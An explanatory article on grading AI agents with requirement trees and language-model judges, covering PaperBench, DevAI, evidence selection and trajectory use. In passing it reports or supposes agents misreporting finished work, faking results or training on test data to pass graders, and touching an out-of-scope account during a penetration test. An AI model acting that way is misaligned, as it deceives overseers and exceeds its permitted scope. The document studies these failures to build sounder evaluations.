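# Grading AI Agents with Requirement Trees: Leaf-by-Leaf Judging by Language Models

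## What a requirement tree is and how it is graded

A requirement tree is a scoring guide for work that is too large to grade all at once. It starts with one broad requirement, such as that a codebase reproduces the results of a research paper. Whoever writes the tree keeps splitting this requirement into narrower ones until a grader can answer each with yes or no. The answers then combine into one score. Since 2024, researchers have used such trees and simpler variants to grade the work of AI agents. The grader is usually another language model, because agents produce more code and data than people have time to read.

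### Agents, submissions and judges

In this field, an agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. The *submission* is the code, files, reports and any other outputs the agent hands in. The *trajectory* is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and tool outputs.

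An agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. A grader has to check the database to find out whether the reservation exists.

A *judge* is a language model that decides whether a submission meets a requirement. Some judges read only the text an evaluator gives them, while others have tools and can open files. Ordinary test programs can check some requirements more cheaply, but it is hard to write a test for whether an unfamiliar codebase implements a method the way a paper describes it. Language models can at least attempt that, but they are less predictable than test programs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

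The main examples are two benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them). *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) introduced the older one, DevAI. It has 55 AI development tasks, such as setting up a script that hides text in generated images, and 365 requirements in total. Each task has a short list of requirements with links showing which depend on which, so DevAI is not strictly a tree, but its judges also check the requirements one by one.

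The other is OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025. Its agents must replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, without using the original code (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, *PaperBench*, 2025). Each of the 20 papers has its own tree, with between 69 and 1,963 lowest-level requirements, and the trees have 8,316 in total.

### Why one overall verdict is hard to make and hard to check

The most obvious obstacle is size. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single replication attempt. A language model reads faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and PaperBench submissions often exceed that limit, so the evaluator has to leave something out. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service conversations, the judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool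 result, and the middle was cut from any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. With such cuts, a judge can pass a run without seeing the step that went wrong. The study's main finding was a bias towards false passes (passes for work that should have failed), though the cuts may not have caused it.

Even when everything fits, a judge can be unreliable. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well judges pick the better of two complete trajectories. Accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and fell sharply past 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges also often failed to mark down a safety violation that came after a long harmless stretch. A judge grading a single submission might do better, because it doesn't have to read two trajectories at once.

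A single verdict on partly successful work is also hard to interpret. If an agent writes correct code for a method but never gets the experiments to finish, a judge could count that as half a replication or as none. When the judge gives only one number, nobody can see how it weighed the parts. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, a single holistic score correlated with expert judgement at only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. Splitting the judgement into criteria specific to each question closed most of the gap with the experts. However, that evaluation covered answers to legal questions, and such answers are much smaller than a codebase.

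Checking a single verdict is harder still, because a person who disagrees with it has no place to start. An overall figure can also mislead, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated support desk and injected faults into them, including four types that left the final reply to the customer unchanged. For those four types, a judge that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because its input was identical in both cases, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. Real submissions are messier than a scripted support desk, so the perfect record probably would not carry over.

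Teachers have long distinguished *holistic* rubrics, which produce one mark from all the criteria at once, from *analytic* rubrics, which take the criteria one at a time. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply this distinction to AI grading and describe holistic marking as faster and analytic marking as more informative. *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* notes, in the context of medical research education, that analytic marking is less suitable when the criteria are hard to separate. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, use a narrower category, *atomic* rubrics, in which every criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. Requirement trees with pass-or-fail leaves fall into this category. Some educators would call such a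 list a checklist and reserve "rubric" for guides that describe several levels of quality, but writers on AI use "rubric" for both.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) provides evidence that, on research replication, splitting up the judgement brings the judge closer to people. It compared two judges built on the same coding agent, one with a rubric written for each task and one with the same general prompt for every task. The rubric judge's rankings of the submissions correlated better with human rankings, and it ranked more consistently than the humans did. It still disagreed with the humans on several tasks.

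In one study of school exams, however, a list of criteria added almost nothing once the judge had a model answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive judge configurations grade the same exam answers under three conditions, and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and essentially the same (0.888) with the criteria removed but the official answer kept. Removing both cut reliability to 0.628 and inflated the scores. A replication attempt has no comparable model answer, since two correct codebases may share hardly a line. The requirements probably serve part of the same purpose by stating what any correct submission must contain.

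### The parts of a tree

Every requirement in the tree is a *node*, and the top one is the *root*. A requirement that splits into narrower ones is their *parent*, and the narrower ones are its *children* and each other's *siblings*. A *leaf* is a requirement with no children. The judge grades only the leaves, and its decision on each is the *verdict*, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Grading only the leaves works only if passing all the children of a node amounts to fulfilling the node, and Starace and colleagues built their trees to have that property.

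One of the PaperBench trees is for a reinforcement-learning paper on a method called FRE. The root requirement is to reproduce the paper, and one of its children is to implement the necessary methods. The levels below that narrow to the model architecture, then a network with an encoder and a decoder, then the encoder alone. One leaf under the encoder covers how it handles the reward, a number the learning system receives as a measure of how well it is doing. The code must rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, which sorts it into 32 bins. A grader can check this arithmetic by looking at the right file, while deciding whether the whole paper has been faithfully reproduced takes an expert days of reading and some judgement.

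Nodes also have a *sibling weight*, which is a node's importance relative to the other children of its parent. The methods node in the FRE tree has weight 3, but a weight of 3 elsewhere in the tree may count for much less of the final score. A node's weight reflects the importance of its whole branch, regardless of how many leaves the branch has. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specification work with trees of at most four levels, uses the same rule.

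A flat list with weights could do some of this, and the branching may help more with writing the requirements than with combining the verdicts. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model working through a tree produced somewhat more of the criteria that experts had written, but combining scores through the tree was not consistently better than using a flat list. They studied single written responses, though, so their findings may not apply to a PaperBench rubric, which has hundreds of leaves.

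### From task to score

Grading with a requirement tree goes through five steps.

1. **Split the task.** People who know the subject write the tree, in PaperBench's case together with an author of each paper. PaperBench agents do not see it and have to work out from the paper what a replication needs.
2. **Collect the evidence.** The evaluators save the submission and, in some systems, the trajectory. The PaperBench team also copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs it there from the start, which separates results that the code produces from results that the agent merely typed into a file.
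3. **Judge the leaves.** The judge receives a requirement together with material from the submission and returns a verdict. In PaperBench it does this separately for every leaf.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards, and the root's score is the final one.
5. **Compare with human graders.** People grade some of the same submissions against the same leaves, and the evaluators measure how well the judge's verdicts match. Starace and colleagues did this for replication attempts on five papers. For DevAI, three experts graded the work of three agents on all 365 requirements and then argued their way to a consensus, which took 86.5 hours in all.

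The last step tests the judge rather than the agent, so evaluators do not repeat it for each new submission. They assume the judge will be about as accurate on new work as it was on the work that people graded.

A small invented tree, used as the example throughout, illustrates the fourth step. An agent has tried to replicate a paper. The tree's root has three children, and leaves under the same parent have equal weight.

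| Child of the root | Sibling weight | Leaves | Leaves passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method implemented | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Experiments run | 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Result matches | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 6, so the score at the root is

(3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 2.75 / 6 = 45.8%.

In this calculation, the agent's work determines only which leaves pass. Whoever wrote the tree chose the number of leaves and their weights. The same eleven passes would give a different score with other weights or a stricter rule for combining verdicts.

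The 45.8% is the weighted share of requirements that the submission meets. In this example, the agent reproduced none of the paper's findings, and most of the score comes from the code. Starace and colleagues note that a PaperBench rubric could consist only of leaves for matching results, and that they added leaves for code and for running it so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

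An agent can meet many of the requirements and still complete few tasks. On DevAI, the two strongest of the three agents met 43% and 45% of the requirements when Zhuge and colleagues counted each requirement independently, yet each agent completed only one of the 55 tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies much the same procedure to 93 experiments in fields such as photonics and chemistry. Its ten agent configurations had average scores between 27.5% and 59.1%. The best configuration achieved full reproduction, which the benchmark defines as a score above 90%, on 13 tasks.

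## Writing the requirements

Writing the requirements took longer than any other part of building PaperBench. For each paper, Starace and colleagues needed many tens of hours of work, spread over weeks, to get from a first reading to a finished tree. They also found it hard to train other people to write trees of the same quality.

### How a PaperBench tree is made

The PaperBench team chose 42 suitable papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and asked their authors to help, and authors of 20 papers agreed. For each of these papers, two research engineers drafted the tree, and the team reviewed it internally over several rounds. One of the paper's authors then checked the draft for errors and answered questions about the methods and results. This often took several more rounds before the author approved the tree.

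Research papers often leave out details that a replication needs. For each paper, the team collected the authors' clarifications in an *addendum*, which also lists the parts of the paper that are out of scope. Agents receive the addendum with the paper, because a leaf could otherwise require a setting that they had no way to find out. Some papers also have a separate addendum, given only to the judge, with reference information for grading.

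The engineers split the requirements from the top down and stopped when they estimated that an expert who already knew the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. Most leaves must take far less than that, because experts took tens of hours to grade one submission, and the average tree's roughly 416 leaves would take more than 100 hours at 15 minutes each.

One of the shorter leaves in the tree for FRE, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, requires the implementation to consist of "an Encoder-Decoder network, and a FRE-conditioned IQL policy". IQL is an existing learning algorithm, and a policy is the rule by which the trained system picks its actions. Someone who knows the paper could probably judge this leaf by looking for the two components in the code.

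How finely to split requirements also depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues expect that a more reliable judge could work with broader requirements, which would reduce the amount of writing, but they left the trade-off for others to study.

The finished trees range from 94 nodes to 2,551. The largest is for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations.

### Code, execution and results

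Each PaperBench leaf belongs to one of three types, and its type determines which files the judge sees. The examples below come from the tree for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when developers refine it. They mention F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms.

| Leaf type | What the judge decides | Example, in short | Leaves in all 20 trees |
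|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the source code appear to implement something correctly? | The code generates a model's predictions on a test set and scores them to build two datasets | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did a particular step take place when the evaluators ran the submission? | The evaluation of the method without its "frequency prior" ran in every configuration and recorded F1 scores | 4,076 |
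| Result Match | Does the run's output show a particular finding from the paper? | The recorded F1 scores show that removing the frequency prior lowers the average in every configuration | 566 |

A tree could consist of Result Match leaves alone. In theory, Code Development leaves alone would also be enough, because fully correct code will produce the paper's results when someone runs it.

A tree with only Result Match leaves would give almost no information about weaker agents. An agent that wrote all the right code but crashed before the last experiment could score the same as one that submitted an empty folder. A tree with only Code Development leaves would depend on reading the code, which can't fully establish whether it is correct. Code that looks right can still fail because of a missing package or load the wrong column of a dataset.

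Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that keeps only the Code Development leaves. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark in the same agent setup. A lower full score is expected, since results are harder to achieve than plausible code. But the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the code score is a poor guide to how well an agent replicates a paper.

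Result Match leaves make up only 7% of the total, although their effect on the score depends on their weights. The mix of leaf types varies widely between trees. In the largest tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are Execution leaves, while in the forecasting paper's tree 872 of 921 are Code Development leaves. Part of the difference may come from how finely the writers divided the experiments. The Execution example in the table covers every configuration at once, so an agent that ran all but one of them fails it. The writers of the largest tree probably listed many configurations separately, in which case an agent that skipped one would fail only one leaf out of hundreds. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their trees would be just as valid.

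### Requirements that depend on each other

DevAI instead links each task's requirements in a *directed acyclic graph*. The graph is directed because every link runs from a requirement to one it depends on, and acyclic because following the links never leads back to the starting point. Zhuge and colleagues chose AI development as their subject partly because its steps have a natural order, with data processing near the beginning and performance reports at the end. Each of the 55 tasks consists of a plain-language request and a list of requirements, between six and seven on average. The tasks also have a total of 125 *preferences*, which are softer and optional.

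Task 51 is the one about hiding text in images. The user wants the agent to follow a blog post on the technique, and the task has three requirements:

- **R0:** Set up the script that generates the images, following the blog post, in a given file. This depends on nothing else.
- **R1:** Make sure that the images have 1080p resolution and are in the results folder. This depends on R0.
- **R2:** Create control images that contain the hidden word "FUTURE" and save them in the same folder. This depends on R1.

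Here the graph is a chain. In other tasks, a requirement can depend on several earlier ones. For example, a chart of the results needs both the data loading and the model to work.

In a tree, a link connects a whole to one of its parts, and the judge never grades the whole directly. DevAI instead links later steps to earlier ones, and the judge checks every requirement. R0 does not summarize R1 and R2, so an agent can meet R0 and fail both.

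Writers can also make these links too strict. Suppose an agent hides the word perfectly, but the image's resolution is too low. The agent fails R1, and if the scoring accounts for dependencies, it also loses credit for R2, even though the resolution has nothing to do with the hidden word.

PaperBench's requirements also depend on one another, but its trees record this only through the order of siblings. Requirements for matching results come after those for the methods that produce them, so a later sibling may depend on an earlier one. The order doesn't show which earlier siblings a requirement needs. Starace and colleagues regard this as a weakness and suggest dependency graphs as a possible solution.

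### When a requirement is missing

The request in Task 51 ends by asking the agent to verify manually that the hidden text is in the images, but none of the three requirements covers this step. R2 concerns the text itself, so an agent could skip the verification and still meet every requirement. This gap is fairly harmless, because the agent's check doesn't affect whether the text is in the images.

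A missing requirement can do more harm in a tree, because the method assumes that meeting all the children of a node means meeting the node. Suppose the "Method implemented" node in the previous section's invented tree has four leaves, for loading the data, building the model, computing the training objective and running the training. The assumption fails because no leaf requires the code to keep the test examples out of the training data.

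An agent now submits code that trains on the test examples. All four method leaves pass, and so do all 16 leaves for running the experiments. The model has already seen the answers, so it easily reaches the accuracy in the paper, and the result leaf passes too. The submission scores 100% without having replicated anything. If the missing leaf had been there, with the same weight as the other four, the method node would have scored 0.8 and the whole submission

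(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 90%.

This score is still very high for worthless work, and lowering it further would require different weights or a stricter rule for combining verdicts. But with the fifth leaf, anyone reading the verdicts could at least see what went wrong.

All 21 of the judge's verdicts in this example were correct. Comparing the judge with human graders would not reveal the problem, because the humans grade the same leaves. The opposite error, a leaf for something the paper never required, is easier to find because a correct submission will fail it and somebody will probably complain.

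Reviewing requirements one at a time is a poor way to find missing ones. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, in one condition by deleting criteria, and measured the damage in several ways. For one measure, a language model played a panel of experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential. Deleting criteria changed this measure little, because the remaining ones were as essential as before.

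It is more informative to have experts criticise finished work and then look for criticisms that no requirement covers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did this for a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to existing research. The scientists behind the original papers had proposed the research directions and set conditions that a follow-up must meet. Each later read three agent-written follow-ups. The requirements covered all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its goal, 94% of the 133 weaknesses they would have raised as reviewers, and 75% of 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact.

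It is not very surprising that all 41 judgements were covered, since the same scientists had set the conditions. Some of the remaining criticisms would be hard to turn into leaves. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story, and it is difficult to see how a judge could settle that with yes or no. Other criticisms could become new requirements, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding them as agents improve and new kinds of failure appear.

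### Tests for a good leaf

A tree that covers everything is still of little use if its individual requirements are unclear. *SLR-Eval* lists ten qualities of a good criterion. Several concern how faithful the criterion is to the expert discussions behind that benchmark, but four apply to almost any tree: a good leaf is atomic, specific, answerable with yes or no, and distinct from the other leaves.

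The leaf "The code trains the model properly and evaluates it as in the paper" is poorly written. It isn't atomic, because a submission might do the training and skip the evaluation, so it should be split into two leaves. The training half still isn't specific, because a judge would have to look elsewhere to learn which model and data it refers to. A better version is "The code trains the classifier on the training set for 100 epochs", where an epoch is one pass through the data. This version drops the word "properly", which two judges could easily interpret differently. To be fully decidable, the leaf should also specify whether a near miss, such as 90 epochs, is enough. If another leaf already requires the 100 epochs, the new one isn't distinct, and an agent would lose credit twice for one mistake.

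*SLR-Eval* defines distinctness more strictly, requiring that an agent be able to satisfy each criterion independently of every other. This definition cannot work for PaperBench, where results cannot match if the experiment never ran, or for DevAI, where requirements depend on one another by design. For work that proceeds in stages, it seems enough that no leaf repeats another.

Published requirements don't always pass these tests. The FRE leaf quoted earlier combines two components, and a neighbouring branch covers one of them, the encoder-decoder network, in much more detail. A submission without that network loses credit in both places. R1 in DevAI's Task 51 covers both the resolution of the images and the folder they belong in. One of the task's optional preferences is for the system to be able to learn and adapt to unfamiliar technologies, but no judge could tell whether it can from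 a folder of images.

Some automatic quality measures give broad criteria higher scores. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria in their expert-written rubrics, one measure of relevance went up, since a criterion that covers several things is more likely to touch on something important. But a judge would find the merged rubric harder to apply.

A requirement's wording also only partly shows how well it will work. Qian and colleagues instructed a model to write criteria that would separate good responses from bad ones and that different judges would score alike, but neither property improved much. Testing candidate criteria on six sample responses and keeping those that performed best helped more, but almost 18% of the revisions selected this way no longer fitted the task. Removing unsuitable candidates before the trial eliminated this problem. The evidence comes from single written responses,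 and all the differences were small. Still, someone writing a tree could similarly grade a few practice submissions before finalizing the wording.

### How much of the writing models can do

Writing a tree takes a lot of labour, so it would be useful if a language model could do it. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that leading models such as o1 helped greatly with understanding and summarising papers, but could not write reliable trees from start to end, even after much work on the prompts. A model's tree was also hard to correct because it was so large. The researchers thought that people and models working together might do better, and that models could speed up the work by criticising drafts.

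By 2026, models were writing the first drafts for some benchmarks. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists proposed 15 research problems and stated the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 then turned each proposal into a task description and a set of requirements in PaperBench's format, and the scientists edited both line by line. They made 112 edits, about 7.5 per problem.

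Some of these edits fixed the faults described above. One requirement named a setting in one software package. A scientist replaced it with the physical condition behind the setting, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so a submission that uses other software can now meet the requirement. Another requirement was to improve on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The new version checks each function separately and sets a minimum speed-up. But not every edit made the requirements easier to judge. One scientist added a question about readable figures to a leaf about structure and prose, so the judge had to answer two questions at once.

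The number of edits is weak evidence of the drafts' quality. A reader may make few edits because the draft is good or because they are in a hurry, and even a careful reader can fail to notice that a requirement is missing.

The review behind *SLR-Eval* provides clearer evidence because two researchers independently examined every criterion. Three models from different companies had each written criteria from a software proposal and the expert discussion that followed it. One of the models had then merged the lists, scored each criterion on the ten qualities and revised the weak ones. Although this automatic review had checked whether each criterion was atomic and faithful to its source, the researchers still changed or removed 412 of the 1,709 criteria (24%), including 96 that they split and 75 that they dropped. One of the dropped criteria required a mechanism that the experts had only suggested.

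A model then grouped the finished criteria by topic without changing their wording. The PaperBench engineers worked in the opposite direction, from the root down. When the grouping comes last, the parents are little more than headings, so writers can't use the tree to notice that something is missing.

These two projects don't contradict the 2025 finding. In both, experts had already said what mattered, and the models turned their statements into requirements. A model given only a research paper also has to determine what a replication must contain.

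Models are also less useful as critics than the PaperBench team hoped, at least when they judge a rubric by reading it alone. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 both their damaged rubrics and the undamaged originals, and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time, well above chance, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A person using it to check a tree would spend a lot of time on faults that don't exist.

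If a model writes the requirements without expert guidance, having it build a tree instead of a flat list may help. Qian and colleagues tested this on 1,500 prompts for which experts had already written criteria. The same model generated criteria both ways, and two other models judged what share of the experts' criteria each result covered. Because building a tree takes several model calls, they added a control in which the model wrote one flat list for each call used to build the tree.

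| Judge of coverage | Flat list, one run | Flat list, average over the same number of calls | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | 52.17% | 56.78% | 57.39% |
| Llama3.1-405B-Instruct | 42.11% | 41.13% | 43.90% |

The tree did best with both judges. With the DeepSeek judge, it beat a single flat run by 5.2 percentage points but the control by only 0.6. With the Llama judge, it beat the control by 2.8 points. The tree also produced a larger share of valid criteria that the experts had not thought of.

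The control also has a weakness, because it averages the coverage of the separate flat lists, which should give about the same result as a single run. With the DeepSeek judge, however, the two flat results differ by 4.6 points, so something other than the structure can change coverage by nearly as much as the tree's whole advantage. A stronger control would merge the flat lists and remove duplicates, since the merged list should cover at least as much as the best single list. The experiment doesn't test whether a tree would cover more than the merged list.

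The choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of structure, and the two judges' results for the same trees differed by more than 13 points. By either judge's count, the model building a tree missed between 43% and 56% of the experts' criteria.

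## Choosing the evidence the judge sees for each requirement

A well-written leaf can still get a wrong verdict if the judge never sees the file needed to decide it. Someone therefore has to choose which part of the submission or trajectory the judge will read for each leaf.

Part of the problem is length, since PaperBench submissions often don't fit in the judge's context and trajectories are long too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 18 models judged single requirements against either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400. The best model for reports scored 94.7% and the best for trajectories scored 89.4%, where the score is the average of a model's accuracy on met and on unmet requirements. The evidence in a trajectory can also be scattered. For example, a judge may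 have to look at every tool call to check a rule about how the agent may use its tools.

Even a judge with unlimited context would need the right kind of evidence. Source code shows how a program computes a number but not whether anyone ran it, and a results file contains the number without showing where it came from.

The simplest solution is to attach the evidence to the leaf in advance. *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build business web applications, does this for every requirement that a model judges. The evidence might be a list of the code files, the server's last response or a screenshot. For a leaf about the layout of a forum's homepage, the judge gets a screenshot of the page and its HTML. This works when the evaluator knows beforehand where the evidence will be. PaperBench agents organise their code as they like, so the evaluators have to find the evidence afterwards.

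### Rerunning the submission in PaperBench

Every PaperBench submission should contain a script called reproduce.sh that runs all the code needed to replicate the paper. When the agent finishes, the evaluators delete any files it did not commit to its repository, copy the submission to a fresh machine with a GPU, and run the script. The run produces a log, reproduce.log, and any results the code writes. A submission without the script fails all its Execution and Result Match leaves.

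Suppose an agent copies the paper's accuracy into results.csv instead of running an experiment. If the script doesn't write to this file, its modification time will be earlier than the start of the rerun, so the judge will not see it when grading a Result Match leaf.

The check doesn't catch a script that writes the copied number to a file. The file would be new, and the judge of a Result Match leaf doesn't see the source code, so it could easily pass the leaf. The judge should fail the Code Development leaves for the missing method, but this doesn't change the verdict on the result.

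Starace and colleagues limited each rerun to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average. Scripts from agents that attempt more of a paper's experiments will probably take much longer to rerun.

### Selecting files by leaf type

After the rerun, the type of the leaf determines which materials the judge may see.

| Material | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
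| READMEs and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| reproduce.log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files that the rerun created or changed | No | No | Yes |

For an Execution leaf, the judge sees the log but not the output files. If a program saves its scores to a file and prints nothing, the judge has to infer from the code and the absence of error messages that the step ran.

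The permitted files may still be too long, so the PaperBench judge, SimpleJudge, narrows them down in four steps:

1. **Filter the files.** For Code Development and Execution leaves, SimpleJudge keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders of installed packages. For Result Match leaves, it keeps documentation and text files that are likely to contain tables, such as CSV and JSON files, provided that the tables are newer than the start of the rerun.
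2. **Check the length.** If the remaining files fit into the model's context with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge gets all of them.
3. **Rank the files.** Otherwise, the judge model receives the paper, the leaf and a list of file names, and puts the files in order of relevance.
4. **Fill the context.** SimpleJudge adds files in that order until the next one would exceed the limit. Starace and colleagues also mention a maximum of ten files.

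This procedure can miss evidence in at least two ways. The model ranks files by name and folder without seeing their contents, so it may put a file with an uninformative name, such as utils.py, near the bottom even if the file contains the method in question. The filter for Result Match leaves also excludes images, so the judge can't see a result that exists only as a plot.

### What a missed file does to a verdict

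Starace and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that it has received all the files and to treat anything missing as a failure, so that it doesn't give credit for work it hasn't seen. But if the selection left out the file showing that a requirement was met, this instruction makes the judge wrongly fail that requirement.

In the invented tree from the first section, the agent passed three of the four method leaves and scored 45.8% overall. If the judge misses the file that supports one of those passes and fails that leaf, the method node falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the overall score falls to 33.3%.

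A missed file can also cause a false pass. For example, the main script may set training to 100 epochs while a configuration file reduces it to 10. A judge that sees only the script will pass a leaf that requires 100.

Some later benchmarks let the judge leave a requirement undecided. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, the judge can answer "unknown" if it gives one of four reasons: there is no relevant evidence, the evidence is ambiguous, the requirement is unclear, or an image is unreadable. The score covers only the requirements that the judge decided. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday work tasks, has a similar verdict for insufficient evidence but gives no credit for it. *BIABench* also has the judge list the files it relied on for each verdict, and flags any pass that cites no file.

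The choice between these rules can change the score substantially. If the judge in the invented tree answers "unknown" for the leaf whose file it missed, and the evaluator leaves that leaf out of the average, the method node scores 2/3 and the whole submission 41.7%. This is closer to the correct 45.8% than the 33.3% from a false fail. But if the judge instead answers "unknown" for the one method leaf that the agent failed, the method node rises to 1 and the submission to 58.3%. If undecided leaves get no credit, missing evidence can't raise the score, though some good work will go uncredited. A separate "unknown" label is still useful under that rule, because a person can check those leaves and look for the missing file.

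### How the DevAI judge collects evidence

The judge for DevAI collects its evidence with several small components, or modules. Zhuge and colleagues designed eight of them, modelled on how a human evaluator works, and kept five:

- **Graph** maps the project's files, code modules and the dependencies between them.
- **Locate** picks out the files or folders that a requirement refers to, with a limit of five paths.
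- **Read** opens these files. It handles 33 formats, including code, images, videos and documents.
- **Retrieve** searches the trajectory for the most recent steps that ran, loaded or saved the relevant files, and reports any errors or warnings.
- **Ask** gives the collected evidence to a language model, which decides whether the requirement is met and explains why.

Locating files is easier in DevAI than in PaperBench, because DevAI's requirements often name the file they are about. For example, in the task on hidden text in images, the script has to be in src/visualize.py.

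To find out what each module contributes, Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one at a time and had the judge grade the work of OpenHands, one of the three developer agents. They measured the *alignment rate*, the percentage of verdicts that match the human graders' consensus.

| Modules in use | Alignment rate |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% |
| Ask, graph | 75.95% |
| Ask, graph, read | 82.24% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.44% |
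| Ask, graph, read, locate, retrieve | 90.16% |

Together, graph, read and locate corrected about a quarter of all the verdicts. Their separate gains are harder to interpret because they depend on the order in which the modules were added. Locate, for instance, would probably have helped much less if the judge couldn't yet read the files it found. For this agent, adding retrieve changed the result by only about one verdict out of 365.

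The other three modules lowered the alignment rate:

- **Search** looked for similar pieces of code and passed on the best three. Adding it to the four-module judge reduced the rate from 90.44% to 86.06%. Two other search methods also did worse than no search. DevAI projects usually have only a few hundred lines of code, which fit into the context anyway, so the search mainly added noise. Zhuge and colleagues expect it to be more useful for larger projects.
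- **Planning** let the judge decide what to do next. The rate with it was 88.52%. Zhuge and colleagues found the plans unstable and suspect that the judge ended up with inconsistent evidence.
- **Memory** stored earlier verdicts for use in later ones, and the rate with it was 87.97%. The researchers had hoped this would help because DevAI requirements depend on one another. Instead, one wrong verdict could lead to others, and a pass on an early requirement may have made the judge too willing to pass the next.

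The losses from planning and memory are only a handful of verdicts on one agent's work, so they are weak evidence against either idea in general. A stronger model might plan well enough to benefit.

Selecting evidence made grading slower but hardly more expensive. The modular judge took about 118 minutes and cost $30.58 to grade all three agents. A plain language-model judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much ($29.63) because nothing narrowed down what it had to read.

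### With and without the trajectory

Zhuge and colleagues tested the judge in two settings. In the *black-box* setting, it receives only the files the developer agent left behind. In the *gray-box* setting, it also receives the recorded trajectory. The researchers had to add their own code to record the trajectories, and they regard such data as almost impossible to get in practice.

| Developer agent | Black-box alignment | Gray-box alignment |
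|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 88.52% | 92.07% |
| GPT-Pilot | 83.88% | 86.61% |
| OpenHands | 90.44% | 90.16% |

The trajectory helped with two of the three agents, MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. MetaGPT saved an average of only 0.42 code files per task, so its files alone may have given the judge little evidence. That can't explain the gain for GPT-Pilot, which saved the most files of the three. The comparison also somewhat favours the gray-box setting, because the human graders the judge should agree with had the trajectories too.

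A trajectory can make a judge worse. When the plain judge, which has no modules to select the relevant steps, also received MetaGPT's trajectories, its alignment rate fell from 84.15% to 68.86%. It passed 28.7% of the requirements instead of 19.4%, while the human graders passed 22.1%. It may have given credit for work that MetaGPT did but never saved. The plain judge did improve with the trajectories of the other two agents.

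If a trajectory is too long, it matters which part the evaluator cuts. With GPT-Pilot, the alignment rate was 86.61% with the beginning cut and 82.51% with the end cut, which is lower than the 83.88% without any trajectory. The last steps show the final state of the project, so a judge that doesn't see them may assess a version that the agent later repaired or broke.

Cutting the middle of each step worked best. Error messages tend to come early in a tool's output, while the file paths and exact locations of the errors come near the end. When the researchers cut the end of each step instead, giving the judge the trajectory no longer helped. The customer-service study from the first section also cut the end of its tool results, which may have removed evidence useful to its judge.

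### Letting the judge search the trajectory

For some tasks, the trajectory is the main thing to grade. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) grades agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer network to find its weaknesses. Its requirement tree covers what the agent achieved and how it behaved, including whether it stayed within the agreed limits. The trajectories averaged 138 tool calls, which was too much for some judge models to read at once.

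The judge therefore receives one leaf and a set of tools. It can look up which tools the agent had, search the agent's tool calls for particular inputs or outputs, and save notes on what it finds. The notes let a smaller model work through a long trajectory without keeping all of it in context. Each leaf has its own instance of the judge, so a mistaken note shouldn't affect other leaves the way errors in DevAI's memory module did.

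How well this works depends on how thoroughly the judge searches. One requirement was that the agent leave an out-of-scope user account alone, and in some runs it did not. Many of the open-weight judge models read a handful of tool calls, saw no mention of the account and marked the requirement as met, with more than a hundred calls unread. The leading commercial models searched for the account's name and found it.

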